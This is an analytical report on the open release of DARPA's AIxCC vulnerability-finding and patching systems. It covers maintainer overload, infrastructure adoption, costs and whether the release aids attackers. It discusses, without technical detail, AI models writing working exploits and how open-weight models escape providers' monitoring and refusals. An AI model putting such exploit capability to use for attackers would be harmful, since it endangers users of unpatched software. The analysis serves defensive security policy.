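According to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the main problem since spring 2026 has been the number of good reports. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives about 70. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Wider use of the AIxCC systems could make this worse, since people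 who run the same systems with the same models will tend to find the same flaws.

People cannot check findings as fast as AI produces them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities were found in six months and that staff had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial of MDASH by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

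Fixing the bugs takes even longer. By August 2026, Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 potential bugs in a newer initiative covering 70 open-source codebases. Projects had merged fixes for 466 of these, and fixes for another 213 were still open. The other 1,357 had no fix, but some may not need one because the total includes reports closed during triage.

The AIxCC systems suit this situation better than tools that only report suspected flaws, because they can supply a PoV and a patch together. However, the Apache POI case shows that a PoV does not establish whether a crash matters to the project. The patches need checking too. Diecks cites a review of 630 AI-generated patches in which 20 to 40 per cent were semantically incorrect. OpenSSF and OSTIF plan to have people check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. This would save maintainers some work, but it depends on finding enough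 qualified reviewers.

### Slow uptake in critical infrastructure

DARPA also hoped to help the operators of power plants, hospitals and similar services. It has briefed several of the councils through which these industries coordinate on security and has introduced operators to the teams. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive in spring 2026 that progress had been "really slow". Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organisations.

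Nighswander gave several reasons, and making the source code free does not address any of them. Some operators do not understand how the systems would work in their environment, and others think their own security staff are enough. Some are interested but cannot get permission, which Nighswander called the biggest limitation so far.

The most successful project so far is Trail of Bits' work with the US Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices. Michael Brown, an engineer at the company, said it had fixed many vulnerabilities but gave no number. ARPA-H, which co-sponsored AIxCC, is part of the department, so the project is weak evidence of demand beyond the programme's backers.

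The project is also not evidence that operators can use the released code. Buttercup needs source code, but device makers usually supply firmware, the software built into a device, only in binary form. Trail of Bits therefore built an entirely new system for the work.

Carney expects operators to benefit indirectly as well, because their suppliers' products include open-source packages. A fix in such a package can protect a hospital, for example, but only after the supplier adopts it and the hospital updates the device. Many operators have trouble testing patches on their customised equipment, and some cannot install them at all.

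### Are the systems cheaper?

The finalists say running their systems costs far less than scanning code with the leading AI companies' models. Trent Brunson, a research director at Trail of Bits, said companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on model use without realising it and get little useful information. Trail of Bits and Theori both sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in this comparison. Cybersecurity Dive repeats the claim but gives no price for running a finalist's system on the same code.

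The available figures do not settle the matter. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, one run of the company's system confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, which few open-source projects could afford, but this works out to about $1,270 per vulnerability. In the AIxCC final, the cheapest of the larger systems spent about $1,600 per correct patch. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the AIxCC figure includes cloud computing and counts only patches that passed expert review, and models have improved since.

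The first OSS-CRS test looks much cheaper, at no more than $40 in model use per bug. But it found only ten bugs, and maintainers had confirmed or fixed four of them when the results came out.

Price may now matter less to open-source maintainers because AI companies have begun to offer them help. In June 2026 OpenAI launched Patch the Planet, a programme to help open-source projects deal with bugs (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). In October Anthropic began offering regular free scans by its strongest models to projects that sign up. These projects do not have to install a cyber reasoning system or pay for its queries. Anthropic's offer does not cover infrastructure operators' private code, so a cheaper system that they can run themselves could still be useful to them.

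## Whether the release helps attackers as well as defenders

A cyber reasoning system searches for software flaws the same way no matter who runs it. A maintainer can use the results to repair the software, while an attacker can keep them secret and look for a way to break in. Security specialists call such tools dual use. How much the release helps each side depends on which parts of this work the systems do and how scarce the skills for those parts already were.

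### What attack and defence share

| Step | Does an attacker need it? | Does a defender need it? | Did the final reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Producing an input that triggers it | Yes | Usually, as proof | Yes |
| Building an exploit that works on a deployed system | Yes | Sometimes, to show that the flaw matters | No |
| Writing and testing a patch | No | Yes | Yes, most of all |

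An exploit uses a flaw to get something an attacker wants, such as control of a computer. It is usually much harder to produce than a crash because it has to work on software in everyday use, which often has protections against attack. Some flaws let an attacker crash a program but do nothing more.

DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge focused on exploiting compiled programs, as Zhang and colleagues point out, whereas AIxCC focused on finding and repairing flaws. Three of the released systems contain what the study calls an exploit agent, but it only writes the input that triggers the flaw, after another agent has worked out how to reach the faulty code.

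Michael Brown of Trail of Bits told Air & Space Forces Magazine in August 2025 that it was fortunate the contest did not require exploits. His company's research for the UK's AI Security Institute had found that language models wrote good patches but were much worse at writing exploits.

That was no longer true of the best models by spring 2026. Anthropic tested whether its models could write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that a later version had fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the test. The AIxCC systems don't write exploits, but this is a weaker safeguard than it was at release, because someone with access to a model like Mythos Preview could use it to write exploits for the flaws that a released system finds.

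### DARPA's argument

Before the final, Carney dismissed the possibility that adversaries would benefit from the published tools. According to SIGNAL Media's *AI Cyber Challenge Prepares for Final Battle* (2025), he cited a study of nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, of which the most active ransomware groups had exploited only four. He concluded that the "availability of vulnerabilities is not the limiting factor for our adversaries". Defenders have to put enormous effort into analysing and patching their software, so on this view the release helps them and not attackers.

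The argument is plausible for criminals who rely on publicly known flaws, because they already have far more than they use. It is weaker for attackers such as intelligence agencies, which may want a flaw that nobody else knows about in one particular product, because such flaws can be scarce. The large number of unused vulnerabilities also does not show that the ransomware groups had all they wanted. Many flaws are in products that few people use or require access that outsiders lack, so a larger supply would also contain more useful ones. SIGNAL Media does not name the study, so the figure is hard to check.

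### What happened when the supply grew

The rapid rise in publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 offers a rough test of Carney's claim. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching.

About 1.4 per cent of the 2026 vulnerabilities had been used in attacks, a share that VulnCheck describes as stable. A stable share counts against the strong form of Carney's argument, that the supply of known flaws makes no difference to attackers. If that were true, doubling the number of known flaws would leave the number exploited unchanged, and the share would halve. A constant share of a larger total means more exploited flaws, and VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited flaws by mid-November.

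The share of published flaws that are exploited is a poor measure, and Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, deliberately does not calculate it. The count of published flaws has grown partly because more organisations can now issue official vulnerability numbers, a change that has not increased the count of exploited flaws.

Evidence from the first half of the year supported Carney more. According to The Next Web, about 200 vulnerabilities came under attack within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, apparently counting only the first half of each year. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported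 that a VulnCheck researcher concluded in July that AI was, for now, helping vulnerability research more than exploitation.

The later figures are worse. VulnCheck added 495 exploited vulnerabilities to its catalogue in the first six months. If the November total uses the same definition, the catalogue gained nearly 870 more in the next four and a half months, more than doubling the monthly rate. Google uses a narrower definition but also found an increase, counting 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*).

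None of this proves that the larger supply caused the additional attacks, because attackers also had better AI tools. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to faster attacks on flaws already public. They suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and disclosure notices than to search for unknown flaws.

VulnCheck's data fit this explanation. The median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29 to 23 per cent.

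One case shows how a defender's discovery can help attackers. An autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which sells remote-access tools. Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Finding and disclosing the flaw was right, but it put users who did not install the fix quickly in more danger. Many organisations are slow to install fixes, and Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H told Air & Space Forces Magazine that healthcare takes 491 days on average to patch software.

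The PHP emergency of October 2026 turned out better. An estimated 70 per cent of websites use PHP. On 21 October its developers issued urgent fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. Defenders had found the flaws first, but many websites still had to install the fix before attackers caught up.

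Carney was right that patching is a severe limit on defenders, but the 2026 figures do not support his claim that a larger supply of flaws would make little difference to attackers.

### The case against open release

Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the tools offer defenders a great deal but could also favour attackers who obtain the same data.

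In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues name three ways in which people could misuse work from the competition:

- They could adapt the systems' designs to generate exploits automatically.
- They could use the study's own classification of techniques to build offensive tools faster.
- They could use the competition data, especially the inputs that trigger real vulnerabilities, before users have installed fixes.

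The first path is the most serious risk from the code itself. The systems already do much of the work that comes before an exploit, including building the software, choosing suspicious code and confirming that a flaw is real, so an attacker who wanted to go further could build on them. The second path probably adds little, because the code was public before the study appeared.

DARPA has so far limited the third by withholding the logs from the final. If it published the logs too early, attackers would probably act quickly. According to Cornelißen, the security company CrowdStrike found that 88 per cent of attacks using a public demonstration of a flaw began within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication. The published challenges are much less dangerous, since the organisers planted most of the flaws in copies that nobody uses.

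In the final, the systems patched only about half of the real vulnerabilities they found, which strengthens the concern that the release could help attackers. If the same happened in everyday use, defenders would still have to fix the other half. An attacker would need only one suitable flaw, and would not have to write a patch, pass a project's tests or persuade a maintainer to accept it.

Better models still often fail to repair vulnerabilities. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing the program, and few patches met that standard. The models often repaired only some of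 the affected code, or added checks that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers deliberately chose complicated repairs, so the result probably understates how well models fix ordinary bugs. But complicated flaws in widely used software are among those that attackers value most.

### The reply from OSS-Fuzz

Zhang and colleagues respond that cyber reasoning systems repair vulnerabilities as well as find them. They compare the release with OSS-Fuzz, which rests on the idea that defenders benefit if they can find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. They therefore judge that the security benefits of publishing their study outweigh the risks.

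Defenders have an advantage over attackers. When a maintainer fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it against computers that receive the update, including an attacker who had found it in secret. If both sides run the same tools on the same code, defenders should find and fix many of the flaws that attackers find.

But the release only helps defenders if they run the tools. Google operates OSS-Fuzz and tests the enrolled projects continuously, so their maintainers benefit without running the fuzzers themselves. DARPA published code that others have to set up and pay to use, and there is little sign that outsiders have done so. The comparison with OSS-Fuzz is therefore a better description of what the release could achieve than of what it has achieved so far.

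Even if AI favors defenders in the long run, the transition could be dangerous. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google Cloud executive deSouza (2026) predicts that AI will eventually make code harder to exploit than ever. Until then, deSouza expects "a critical window of risk" while defenders repair existing software and attackers use similar AI capabilities against it.

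### Evidence of misuse

There appears to be no public report of an attacker using the released AIxCC code, and there is little independent discussion of the risk. Reese's warning was about the technology in general, and when the competition ended, Axios stressed how the code could help infrastructure operators improve their defences.

The lack of reported misuse is only weak evidence that none has happened. Attackers rarely explain how they found a flaw, and investigators of a break-in usually see the exploit but not the tool that found the flaw. No one has to register before downloading the code. Legitimate use by outsiders has also left few public traces, even though those users have less reason to hide it.

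Attackers use AI for related work. In May 2026 Google reported the first case where it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first. The case shows that the threat is real, but not that the AIxCC release contributed to it.

### How much the published code added

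Fuzzers, static analysers and coding agents were available before August 2025. In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory tests, ordinary fuzzing found about half the planted flaws and a simple agent patched about half. An attacker could have assembled a similar setup without the release. The finalists mostly added the engineering that connects these tools and methods for reaching flaws that fuzzing misses. This saves a capable attacker time, but the obstacles to running the competition versions would have stopped many less capable ones. OSS-CRS has since removed some of those obstacles for attackers and defenders.

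The systems also depend on language models that DARPA did not release, mostly Anthropic's and OpenAI's. These companies can watch for misuse, refuse suspicious requests and close accounts. They also have programmes that vet users who want to do security work with their models.

This check has limits even for commercial models. Defenders and attackers can scan the same public code with very similar requests, so a provider may have trouble telling them apart. Strict refusals would also hurt maintainers who use the systems as DARPA intended.

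Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the check further. A provider cannot see how people use a downloaded model or take it back. Users can also connect such a model to the released code fairly easily, since OSS-CRS lets them switch to a model on their own hardware. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months. If that gap holds, controls on a new commercial model would delay the spread of similar abilities by only about that long.

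TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has already helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects. Z.ai has published the weights of earlier GLM models.

It is less clear how well the AIxCC systems would work with open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues write that the teams explored such models only minimally, because they had little reason to try anything but commercial ones. An attacker who switched to an open-weight model might have to rewrite prompts and accept worse results, though the gap should narrow as open-weight models improve.

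### Open and restricted release

Anthropic took the opposite approach in spring 2026, when it said Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly. Tyler Nighswander of Theori was less alarmed, telling Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". The two cases differ because Mythos Preview is a model that can write exploits, while the software DARPA published needs somebody else's model to do most of its reasoning.

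Restricting a model gives defenders time to act before attackers have the same ability, but it leaves the developer to decide which defenders get help first. A small project or a hospital may not get access, and outside researchers cannot examine how the model works. Anyone can download and examine the AIxCC systems, but DARPA cannot withdraw them if they turn out to be harmful.

Restricting access also does not solve the shortage of people to check and fix flaws. By July, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, its vulnerability-finding programme. According to VulnCheck, only 126 had become published vulnerabilities, and attackers were known to have exploited one. The Next Web reported that more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy. By 9 November, the number of published vulnerabilities had risen to 442, still a small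 fraction of the findings announced in the spring.

OpenAI's Linux project, published in November 2026, went further than AIxCC by including exploitation. Its system identified 1,724 flaws in the kernel and exploited 948 of them in testing to gain administrator-level control, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). It used at least ten previously unknown techniques. All 948 were local flaws, so an attacker would already need to be able to run programs on the computer. OpenAI also generated patches for them.

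Building exploits has a defensive purpose here. A crash alone may not convince a maintainer that a flaw matters, as Apache POI's policy on exceptions shows, but a working exploit can, and it also helps defenders decide what to fix first. In an attacker's hands, though, the same pipeline would be considerably more dangerous than any of the AIxCC systems, because it builds exploits, a step the competition left out. The $1.2 million cost would exclude most individual criminals, but not a government or a rich criminal group.

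*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the pipeline publicly but used a model it had not released. This withholds the most powerful part while sharing the method and, through the patches, some of the benefit. DARPA could not have done quite the same, because it wanted other people to run the systems on their own software. Its release also came when the best available models were still poor at writing exploits. A government agency planning a similar release now would have to consider what the code could do with much stronger models, including ones that no provider can switch off.
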